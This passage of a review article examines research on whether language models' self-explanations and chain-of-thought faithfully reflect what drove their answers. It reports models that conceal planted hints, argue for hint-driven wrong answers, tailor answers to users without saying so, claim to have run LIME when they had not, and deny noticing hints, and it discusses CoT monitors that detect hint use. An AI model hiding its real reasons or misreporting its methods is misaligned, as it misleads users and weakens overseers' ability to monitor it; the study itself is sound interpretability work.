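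There is good evidence that the tests were weak. ChatGPT gave its confidence in round numbers, and removing words often did not change it. It gave 0.9 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and 0.8 when only "One of the" and "movies" remained. Deleting a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words under the explain-first prompt and 54.5% under the predict-first prompt. Occlusion gives all of these words a score of zero, so it cannot rank them. For comparison, deleting the top word flips about 25% of labels with RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that researchers fine-tune for one task.

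ChatGPT's word scores were coarse as well. The average review had 18.2 words, but only 2.72 different scores when the explanation came first and 5.69 when it came second, typically values like 0.5 and 0.75. Huang and colleagues think ChatGPT was imitating people, who would not score a word to three decimal places. When they put worked examples with finer scores in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to copy the example's score for a word such as "the" whenever that word came up again.

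The word scores ChatGPT gives have none of the guarantees of Shapley values. One reviewer complained that a film's star spends all of it in a coma, which is "never a good sign". ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, "sign" 0.6, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. Its scores for the whole sentence add up to 2.3, which is strongly positive, but it then labelled the review negative. The scores seem to reflect each word's usual sentiment more than its effect on this prediction.

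### When the model ignores its input

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) argue that unclear results like these can come from models that are bad at the task. They tested Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3, open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on natural language inference (using e-SNLI), fact-checking, and identifying a medical occupation from a biography. They asked each model to name the important words, and also calculated lists of important words from gradients and from attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each token as it processes the others. Then they masked the words on each list and counted how many predicted labels changed.

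On e-SNLI, which has three possible labels, the models got 31% to 38% right, about the same as guessing. Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word of the input, none of Mistral's or Llama 2's labels changed. If a label doesn't depend on the text, no list of words from that text can explain it, so there is no point in comparing the words the model names with the words attribution finds.

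They therefore fine-tuned the models on 5,000 labelled examples and repeated the test. These are the shares of e-SNLI labels that flipped afterwards:

| Masked words | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Chosen at random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Ranked by gradient times input | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Marked by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
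| All words | 68.7% | 57.3% | 81.3% |

For two of the three models, the words the model named mattered less than random words. Attribution did far better, and Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that it is more faithful because it works from the model's internal processes.

This is the strongest result against self-explanation in the early studies, but some of the gap may come from models failing to follow instructions. Fayyaz and colleagues note that models sometimes named the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text. A list with too few usable words masks less of the input and so flips fewer labels. The gap was also smaller on other tasks. In fact-checking, masking the models' own words flipped 7% to 11% of labels after fine-tuning, while masking the words chosen by gradient times input flipped 11% to 14%.

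Fine-tuning may have put self-explanation at a disadvantage, because it trained the models to give labels but not to explain them. On e-SNLI, the overlap between the words Llama 3 named and the words people had marked fell from 43 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, even as the model got much better at the task. The medical biographies offer a partial check on this effect, since the models already classified 83% to 90% of them correctly without fine-tuning. There, gradient methods did clearly better for Mistral and Llama 2, but the words Llama 3 named flipped 36.9% of labels, compared with 28.8% for gradient times input. Low accuracy explains why so many of the earlier flip rates were close to zero, but not all of the disagreement about which method is better.

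### Words a person would pick

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, used models without fine-tuning and found no advantage for attribution. They had Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma find the hazard in the titles of 200 food recalls and judge the sentiment of 200 excerpts from film reviews. After each answer, they asked the model which phrases had influenced it most. On average, these phrases matched the ones people had marked more closely than gradient and attention scores did. For the film reviews, the gradient and attention scores did not correlate with the human choices.

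To test faithfulness, Randl and colleagues masked each text a fifth at a time, once starting with the most important tokens and once with the least important. The models' phrases did at least as well as attribution overall, but so did phrases marked by people who knew nothing about how the models worked. They infer that self-explanations do well on these tests because they imitate human judgement. A model might name "salmonella" as the reason for labelling a recall "biological" because any reader would. If the model did rely on that word, the explanation is accurate, but not because the model examined its own processing.

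*Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025), a follow-up by the same group, calls these lists the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. The paper covers models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the pattern is not limited to small ones.

The results of Fayyaz and colleagues fit this view. After fine-tuning, the words people had marked flipped more labels than the words the model named, for every model and every task, so the human choices were a better guide to which words those models relied on. However, Fayyaz and colleagues disagree with Randl and colleagues about whether gradient methods or self-explanations come closer to the human choices. In their fine-tuned models, gradient methods came closer on e-SNLI and fact-checking, and self-explanations came closer only on the biographies, for two of the three models.

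Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, are more favourable to self-explanation. They found the models' word lists faithful, while attribution put much of its weight on formatting tokens, which have no bearing on the prompt's subject. Randl and colleagues saw something similar with punctuation. Such scores may well be accurate, since a model needs formatting and punctuation to process a prompt and may change its output without them, but they are not much use to someone who wants to know which words of a review decided the label.

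Brandl and Eberle's test deletes words one after another, so it needs a ranking, which a model's list of named words doesn't have. They ranked the words by measuring their effects on the output and repeatedly choosing the word with the largest effect. The same words did less well in random order. The good result is therefore partly due to the measurements, which are a form of attribution.

Language models can identify important features well when they have evidence. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models to explain the predictions of much simpler classifiers. When the prompts included 16 altered inputs and the classifier's output for each, the models identified the important features about as well as LIME and SHAP. A model explaining its own prediction in a single reply has no such data about itself.

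Asking a model to edit a text gives it a more definite target than asking it for a list of words. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, told ten models to change an input as little as possible so that their own label would flip, then checked whether it did. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of successful edits. When the models first had to name the words behind their prediction and then edit those words, the edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked, but they flipped fewer labels. Naming the words seems to have drawn the models towards words a person would choose and away from those that affected their own output.

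### GPT-5 and Claude on matching records

Since size helps, the early results may be too pessimistic about larger and newer models. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. If one record lists a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750, a good explanation would give high scores to "D850" and "D750", because the records don't match on account of that difference.

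The models scored either whole fields, such as the product name, or single words. Teofili and colleagues compared these scores with those of two post-hoc methods designed for the task. LEMON is a variant of LIME, and CERTA copies values into a record from other records and counts how often changing each field flips the answer. To measure faithfulness, they removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scored, plotted the model's accuracy, and calculated the area under the curve. A smaller area means that accuracy fell sooner, because the highest-scored features were the ones that mattered to the model's answers.

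Self-explanations averaged between 0.13 and 0.32 over ten datasets, while the post-hoc methods averaged below 0.1. The differences between self-explanations and post-hoc methods were smaller with a stronger model, but all were statistically significant. The smallest, 0.048, was between GPT-5 and LEMON on single words, when GPT-5 had written a CoT first. The largest, 0.247, was between Llama and CERTA.

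Writing a CoT before scoring helped GPT-5 and Llama when they scored whole fields. It made little difference for single words, and almost none for Claude. The scores also changed with the prompt. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), rankings from different prompts agreed at about 0.6 for GPT-5 and often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how a model processes each prompt, but a user would not get one stable explanation.

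Claude's scores were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong. Without worked examples in the prompt, the faithfulness measure was 0.47 to 0.48 worse for wrong answers than for right ones, while it hardly changed for the post-hoc methods. This is a serious weakness because users often want an explanation to find out why a model went wrong. The measure may exaggerate the weakness, because it tracks whether the model's answer is correct rather than whether the answer changed. An explanation can therefore score worse when removing its top features turns a wrong answer into a right one.

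Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 replies from each. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ between the records and negative scores to fields that agree, and it said clearly that it had not run LIME. GPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and even gave the formula for its weights, but in several replies it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods in different replies, including word similarity, SHAP and alphabetical distance. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm, so when GPT-5 claimed to have run LIME, it was giving a second unfaithful explanation, this time of how it had produced the first.

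### What deletion tests reward

Almost all of these studies judge explanations by removing words, and some attribution methods also work by removing words. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proves that no list can beat occlusion at flipping labels by deleting a single word, because occlusion's top word is by definition the one whose deletion most lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. In the "not bad" example, the comprehensiveness of a one-word list is that word's occlusion score. Huang and colleagues saw the effect in their results, where occlusion had the highest flip rate under both prompts but was not the best on comprehensiveness or sufficiency under either.

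CERTA and LEMON have a similar advantage in the entity-resolution study, because both search for features that change the answer when altered, which is close to what the test measures. They are still the better choice for someone who wants to know what would happen if a field were missing, but the size of their lead over self-explanation is weaker evidence about faithfulness in general.

This cannot explain the results of Fayyaz and colleagues, because gradient methods don't delete anything and still did better. It also cannot explain why the words a model named did worse than random ones.

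A second problem affects every method. Removing a word may change the output because text with missing words is unusual, even if the word was unimportant. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared an ordinary sentiment model with one that had also seen texts with missing words in training. Their accuracy was similar, at 92.9% and 92.4%, but LIME scored worse on the second model. On a scale of 0 to 100, its comprehensiveness was 45.8 instead of 52.4, and its sufficiency, where lower is better, was 5.9 instead of 2.0. Some of LIME's apparent success on the ordinary model may therefore have come from the model's reaction to unfamiliar text.

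Some large chat models refuse to answer when given such text, which is why Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to do its best even if a sentence made no sense. When Randl and colleagues masked entire food-recall titles, Gemma 7B put 92% of them in the class "foreign bodies", while 83% of Llama 3's responses noted that the text was missing. The two models were given different masking symbols, which may partly explain the difference. Gemma 2B classed every fully masked title as "biological". About 30% of its original answers were already "biological", so masking the whole title could not change them, and even a perfect explanation of those answers would have appeared to fail.

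*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove only part of each word by randomly setting some of the numbers in its embedding to zero. The word's importance score determines how many. This keeps the input closer to normal text, but it requires access to the embeddings, which users of commercial models don't have. It also requires a score for every word, so it doesn't suit a model that has only named three words.

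Asking the model takes fewer resources than running a full attribution method, and a user can keep most of that saving while checking the answer. Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method, Ellmer, that asks the model to score features with three different prompts, keeps the features that come up most often, and runs CERTA or LEMON on those alone. With CERTA, the hybrid was almost as faithful as the full method, with an average difference of 0.01. The hybrid approach cut costs by up to a factor of ten. Randl et al. have the model write several edited texts, run it again on each, and keep one that changes the prediction. On average, this took a sixteenth of the time that SHAP needed.

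## Planted hints and contradictory answers

Word lists are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand which words decided a prediction. Planting a hint in the prompt avoids this problem because the experimenter then knows one cause of the answer and can check whether the CoT mentions it.

### How the test works

An experimenter asks a multiple-choice question without a hint and records the answer, for example D. The experimenter then asks it again with a hint that points to another option, for example C. If the model still answers D, the hint had no visible effect and the question drops out of the count. If the model now answers C, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the CoT verbalises the hint. The score is

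verbalisation rate = switched answers whose CoT mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

Suppose 60 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option when a hint is added, and 15 of those 60 CoTs mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is 25%, and the other 45 CoTs count as unfaithful. But a few of the 60 answers may have switched by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. If it changes 12% of its answers without a hint, and the changes are spread evenly over the three other options, about eight of the 200 answers will switch to the hinted option by chance. The hint didn't influence those answers, so omitting it doesn't make their CoTs unfaithful.

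Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that contained either a suggested answer or worked examples whose options were reordered so that the correct one was always the same letter. These features changed the models' answers, but the CoTs did not mention them. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the commentator nostalgebraist says the result rules out the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the CoT.

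### Reasoning models and hints

In April 2025, Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. It used six kinds of hint:

- a suggested answer from a person, such as a Stanford professor
- an earlier turn of the conversation in which the model appears to have chosen the option already
- a black square beside the correct option in every worked example, and beside the hinted option in the question
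- metadata tags that contain an answer
- code for a grader that accepts only one option
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

Across all the hints, Claude verbalised the hint it had used 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access message, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. On average, the models also verbalised hints less often when the questions were harder.

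Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train Claude on questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the CoT argues at length for fish. The training rewarded only the choice of answer, so mentioning the hint brought no additional reward. But such a CoT is more misleading than one that gives no reasons, because the reasons it gives did not lead to the answer.

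These rates are not typical of all reasoning models. The open-weight reasoning models in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* usually mentioned the hint in either the CoT or the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, but that comparison used a single set of questions and only hints that appeal to someone's opinion.

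A larger survey, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026), is harder to interpret. Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials, from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B. However, these figures include trials in which the hint had no effect. In one example, a tag gives the wrong expansion of "GDP", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignores it and answers correctly, so leaving the tag out of the CoT is not a failure. Mehta also searched for words such as "notice" and "expert" to detect mentions, without checking the results by hand.

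When Mehta afterwards asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that the models had deliberately left the hints out. A weaker explanation, that the models found the hints only on rereading, fits equally well, because the prompt was still in the conversation and the follow-up question mentioned hints. Mehta also lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and later denied noticing it, but the reported rates allow for only about 33 denials.

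In Mehta's main experiment, telling models to look for hints and report them raised the verbalisation rate to 100%. In one of the control experiments, models received the same instruction but the question contained no hint, and they still reported one in 68.2% of trials. A high verbalisation rate is therefore not enough to show that a model's CoT is faithful, and experimenters also need to count the hints that a CoT invents.

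### Hints that arrive through a tool

Most planted hints are in the user's message. Models that act as agents also read emails, notes and web pages through tools, and these can reveal what a user would like to hear. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared hints in the user's message with hints the model reads through tools, in 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

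In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. A cue indicates that the user is liberal or conservative, either in a plain summary or through raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer it. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Gema and colleagues required more than a mention of the cue. The CoT had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They combined two rates:

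unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose CoT states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of their CoTs say so, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they read a summary. Unverbalised adoption was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results. The difference between summaries and raw material remained when Gema and colleagues compared cues that the models had rated as equally clear, so the difficulty of reading raw material does not fully explain it.

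A system prompt that told models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unverbalised adoption between tools and users in seven models. In four of these, it did so mostly by increasing the rate for user messages, which is no improvement. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. More reasoning effort reduced unverbalised adoption in OpenAI's two open models but made little difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling.

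The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers. A second judge model reproduced the main findings but gave higher verbalisation rates for every model. The questions also have no single right answer that a cue could lead the model to abandon. Because the cues point to each side of an issue equally often, a model that took a side for some other reason would match the cue about half the time, and there would be no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue, but they cannot remove it.

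### Contradictory answers without a hint

All of these prompts are somewhat artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful CoTs in responses to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, must be wrong about one of them, and the CoTs contain its argument for each answer.

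Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and also when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, which makes no the correct answer. For the second, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. It answered no in 99% of 200 attempts at the first question and 63% of 200 attempts at the second. Each argument looks acceptable alone, but the order of the names made a difference, and that effect appears in neither argument.

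Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

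| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. It is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention most of the hints it used. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while this table counts all pairs, and on most of them the model had no strong bias to reveal. Allowing Claude 64,000 tokens of thinking slightly raised its rate. It then tended to invent reasons for a yes or a no, where with the smaller limit it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information.

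The lowest rates mean little because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the best models' total rates. In earlier versions of the study, with weaker filtering, rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

They also consider whether differences in recall could explain the larger rates. Changing the wording might change which facts a model recalls, and the CoT might then accurately show how the model reasoned from those facts. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film, without any change of argument, so recall could account for some of these. Another 18% involved a change of argument without inconsistent facts, which recall cannot explain. The errors consistently favour one answer, so a bias towards yes or no is probably part of the cause, but a single CoT would not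 reveal it.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found unjustified steps in models' proofs. One problem from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, found a solution for n = 1, tried one example for n = 2 that failed, and wrote that a "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. The answer is correct, but the CoT contains no such examination. The same model classed the step as invalid when shown it in a new conversation. For all three developers tested, reasoning models took such steps less often than ordinary models. These cases mislead readers less than an omitted hint does, because anyone who follows the mathematics can see the gap.

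A later project, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), automated the search for misleading CoTs on prompts without planted hints. It found some CoTs that give a wrong cause for the model's answer, and others that contain no false statements but omit so much that a reader could not predict what the model does.

### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have treated incomplete CoTs as unfaithful. Their title responds to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which criticizes the roughly one quarter of recent CoT papers that treat CoT as a means of interpretability. A model's computation involves many processes, and a readable account must leave some of them out. Zaman and Srivastava therefore hold that a CoT that omits a hint may still be accurate about the factors it mentions.

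They first reproduced the usual result. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the CoTs behind switched answers did not mention the hint, and nearly all omitted it when the hint was metadata or black squares. They then applied other tests to these CoTs. One, from Lanham and colleagues, replaces the CoT with dots and checks whether the answer changes. More than 20% of the CoTs counted as faithful under this test in many settings, and up to 60% did in one. However, the test measures whether the model needed the text, and a model could depend on a CoT that is misleading about why it preferred the answer.

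Their next argument concerns sampling. If a CoT omits a hint because it has room for only some of the relevant factors, another attempt might include it. They generated 128 CoTs per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. With n for the number kept, c for the number that mention the hint, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k of them, the measure is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

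Zaman and Srivastava report the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen CoTs mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, this probability rose steadily with k, and at k = 16 it was almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For the metadata and black-square hints, it hardly rose in any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the CoTs are incomplete, and the lack of a similar rise for the other hints as evidence that chance is not the main reason for it.

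The arithmetic does not support this. The measure rises with k whenever any of the CoTs mention the hint. If each CoT independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. If the chance were 0.1%, that probability would be under 0.02, and the curve would look flat. Different base rates alone can therefore produce both patterns. A user also normally reads one CoT and cannot know which of 16 would have mentioned the hint.

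Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Write x for the original question and r for the CoT the model wrote in response, x′ for the question with the hint and r′ for the CoT it wrote then. Let p(x, r) be the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a CoT. Then, averaged over questions:

direct effect = p(x′, r) − p(x, r)

indirect effect = p(x, r′) − p(x, r)

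The direct effect is the change in probability from adding the hint to the question while keeping the old CoT. The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the new CoT while leaving the hint out. Suppose the probability is 0.10 at first, 0.30 with only the hint added, and 0.55 with only the CoT replaced. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.45.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three datasets, even though the CoTs did not mention the hint. The indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect with black squares and generally smaller with metadata. So these CoTs influenced the answer and were not just added after the model had settled on one. The pattern was less regular in bigger models, and in Qwen3-32B with metadata the indirect effect was negative, which means the new CoTs steered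 the model away from the hinted answer.

An indirect effect does not make a CoT faithful, though. If an experimenter put the CoT that argues for fish after the original question, it would probably raise the probability of "fish", because models respond to arguments in their context. The indirect effect would be large, but the reader would still not learn that a hint had led the model to write the argument.

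Anthropic also found that the CoTs that left out hints were substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Leaving out a factor that decided the answer misleads the reader, whether the CoT is called incomplete or unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself make the rest of a CoT false. A verbalisation rate measures how often a model reports a particular influence, so it isn't a general measure of faithfulness. Their figures for this rate are uncertain because their judge identified mentions with only 36% precision and 31% recall. But when they repeated the tests that alter or remove reasoning, using only CoTs with no hint-related words, their conclusions did not change.

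### When the model needs the reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats the CoT as a scratchpad rather than a report. It expects the CoT to be most revealing when a model cannot do the task without it. The standard hints do not meet this condition, because a model can use "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation of its own experiment.

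METR therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. In one, a note in a software project gives the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, which comes to 4,056. METR estimated how likely each model was to work out each hint without a CoT, then attached the hints to math problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the hint.

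For hints that models could not work out without a CoT, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful CoTs in 21,272 runs. This strongly supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text. However, the result depends on a relaxed definition, under which a CoT is faithful if it either acknowledges the hint or shows every major step in working it out. A CoT that says the numbers came to the model in a dream still passes if it includes the calculation. When METR required the CoT to mention the hint, models were not reliably faithful even on complex hints.

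METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the CoT but not the hint, and asked it to decide whether the model that wrote the CoT had used a hint. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and 96.2% of those that did not. The CoT often failed to mention using the easiest hints, but o3 still detected their use 99% of the time on average, which shows that even an unfaithful CoT can contain evidence that a model used a hint.

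This probably works so well because the problems were hard. A CoT that reaches the right number without a valid derivation looks suspicious. On a question of opinion, a model can argue well for either side, so its CoT may contain nothing suspicious. Gema and colleagues gave a monitor this harder task, asking it to score how far each answer had been tailored to a user's preference. The monitor scored a random answer that followed the preference higher than a random one that did not 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the CoT to the conversation and the answer improved this by one or two percentage points for cues in the user's message and by no detectable amount for cues from tools. Some answers will have matched the preference by chance, which no monitor could identify, and these will have lowered the percentages somewhat.

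If one run in a thousand uses a hint, a detector as accurate as METR's will raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make models rely on the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically ignored them. METR notes that this prompt may have encouraged models to mention the hints. The results are a good reason to read CoTs to check whether a model did something complicated that it should not have done. They are less reassuring for a user who wants to know why a model recommended one option over another, because something may influence that choice without the model needing to write out any steps.

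### Planted shortcuts and attribution

According to Arcuschin and colleagues, nostalgebraist also argues that the alternatives to CoT have similar faithfulness problems and are less expressive. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested feature attribution in a similar way, by planting known causes in text classifiers and checking whether attribution methods found them.

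Researchers took three datasets, two of film reviews and one of comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and made each 20% larger by adding altered examples that contained invented tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1, regardless of the rest of the text. In a harder version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. In a third, a token determined the label only if another special token was present.

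Bastings and colleagues then trained a classifier on the enlarged dataset. It correctly labeled almost 100% of new texts with shortcuts, while a classifier trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. This confirms that the first classifier used the planted tokens and that nothing else in the texts revealed the label. A faithful method should rank those tokens highest. Precision is the share of the top places they occupy, counting one place for a single-token shortcut and two for a pair.

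The table gives precision on short film reviews for two kinds of classifier. BERT is an early Transformer, and the LSTM is an older design that reads text in sequence.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
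| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Attribution can find a planted cause almost every time or miss it most of the time, depending on details that users are unlikely to think about. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce them to one number per word. For BERT, the size of the gradient beat integrated gradients by a wide margin, although it satisfies fewer axioms and does not show which way a word pushed the output. For the LSTM, integrated gradients did better on pairs. Replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask token raised the precision of integrated gradients on single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71, still well below the best method. Results mostly got worse on longer texts.

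These figures are not directly comparable to the 25% and 39% for CoT. The planted tokens completely determined the label, and the classifiers had learned them from thousands of examples, whereas a hint in a prompt is new to the model and competes with what it knows about the question. BERT is also far smaller than current language models and writes no CoT. The experiment does show that attribution fails differently. A CoT can omit the hint, while an attribution method scores every input word but can rank the hint below unimportant ones. Even when "professor" scores high, the reader cannot tell from the score whether the model deferred to the professor or argued against the suggestion.

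Attribution also has trouble with the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. If a model leans towards "no" whatever the question, much of that lean is already in the baseline output. Methods that satisfy efficiency divide only the difference between the baseline output and the prediction among the words, so no word receives a score for the part of the lean in the baseline.

Feature attribution is also harder to interpret when a language model writes a CoT before its answer. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) points out that the model's earlier tokens are then inputs as well as outputs, and can receive much of the total attribution. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a small open model's short answers to 120 factual questions, and found that the tokens the model had already written received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%.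 A reader who sees most of the attribution on the model's own text might conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this inference the self-attribution fallacy, because the scores explain only the choice of the next token, given everything before it.

This mistake would be easy to make in the hint test because, by the final answer, the CoT often contains an argument for option C, which predicts "C" better than a professor's remark a thousand tokens earlier. Nguyen avoids the mistake by keeping the generated text fixed and scoring only the prompt. In the made-up example above, this method would attribute the direct effect of 0.20 to parts of the prompt and leave out the indirect effect of 0.45.

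To capture both, an experimenter has to delete the hint and let the model write a new CoT. This is occlusion applied to a whole phrase, and the planted-hint test uses the same method to establish that a hint mattered. Occlusion would therefore pass that test almost by definition, if the experimenter deleted the right phrase and repeated the question often enough to rule out chance. Occlusion is a better check than reading the CoT for a user who already suspects a particular sentence in a prompt. Without such a suspicion, the user would have to try every sentence, and reading a CoT that happens to mention the hint is much quicker.

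## Cutting and editing the reasoning

Experimenters can delete a hint from the prompt to see whether it affected the answer. They can likewise cut or change the CoT to see whether the answer depends on the written steps. If the model gives the same answer without those steps, readers have much less reason to treat them as an account of how it reached the answer.

### Working it out or writing it up

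A CoT can contribute to an answer because the model reads its own text. If a model adding 17 and 25 wrote "30 + 13" instead of "30 + 12", it would probably answer 43, so the CoT is part of the computation. However, a current model can find the capital of France in a single run through its layers. If a user asked it to reason step by step, any sentences it wrote about the Seine and the French government before answering "Paris" would probably have no effect on the answer. Such a CoT is a rationalisation, which gives reasons for an answer that was already fixed.

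On hard tasks, a model's written reasoning is more likely to be part of its computation because, as Korbak and colleagues argue, a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Difficulty depends on the model, so one model may need to write out steps for a sum that another can do without them.

A model can use a shortcut and follow its written steps in the same response. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites earlier work in which models solved problems both ways at once, with the two routes merging in later layers. If a model gives the same answer after an experimenter removes the CoT, the text was unnecessary, but it may still have played a part in the original run.

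### Four ways to interfere with a chain of thought

Most experiments that cut or edit a model's reasoning derive from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 CoTs for each question. The CoTs averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

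In the truncation test, they cut each CoT after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer straight away. If the answer is already the same after one sentence of four, the other three probably did not decide it. *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer version that measures how much probability the answer loses. With x for the question, y for the answer and r₁ to rₙ for the steps, the score of step i is

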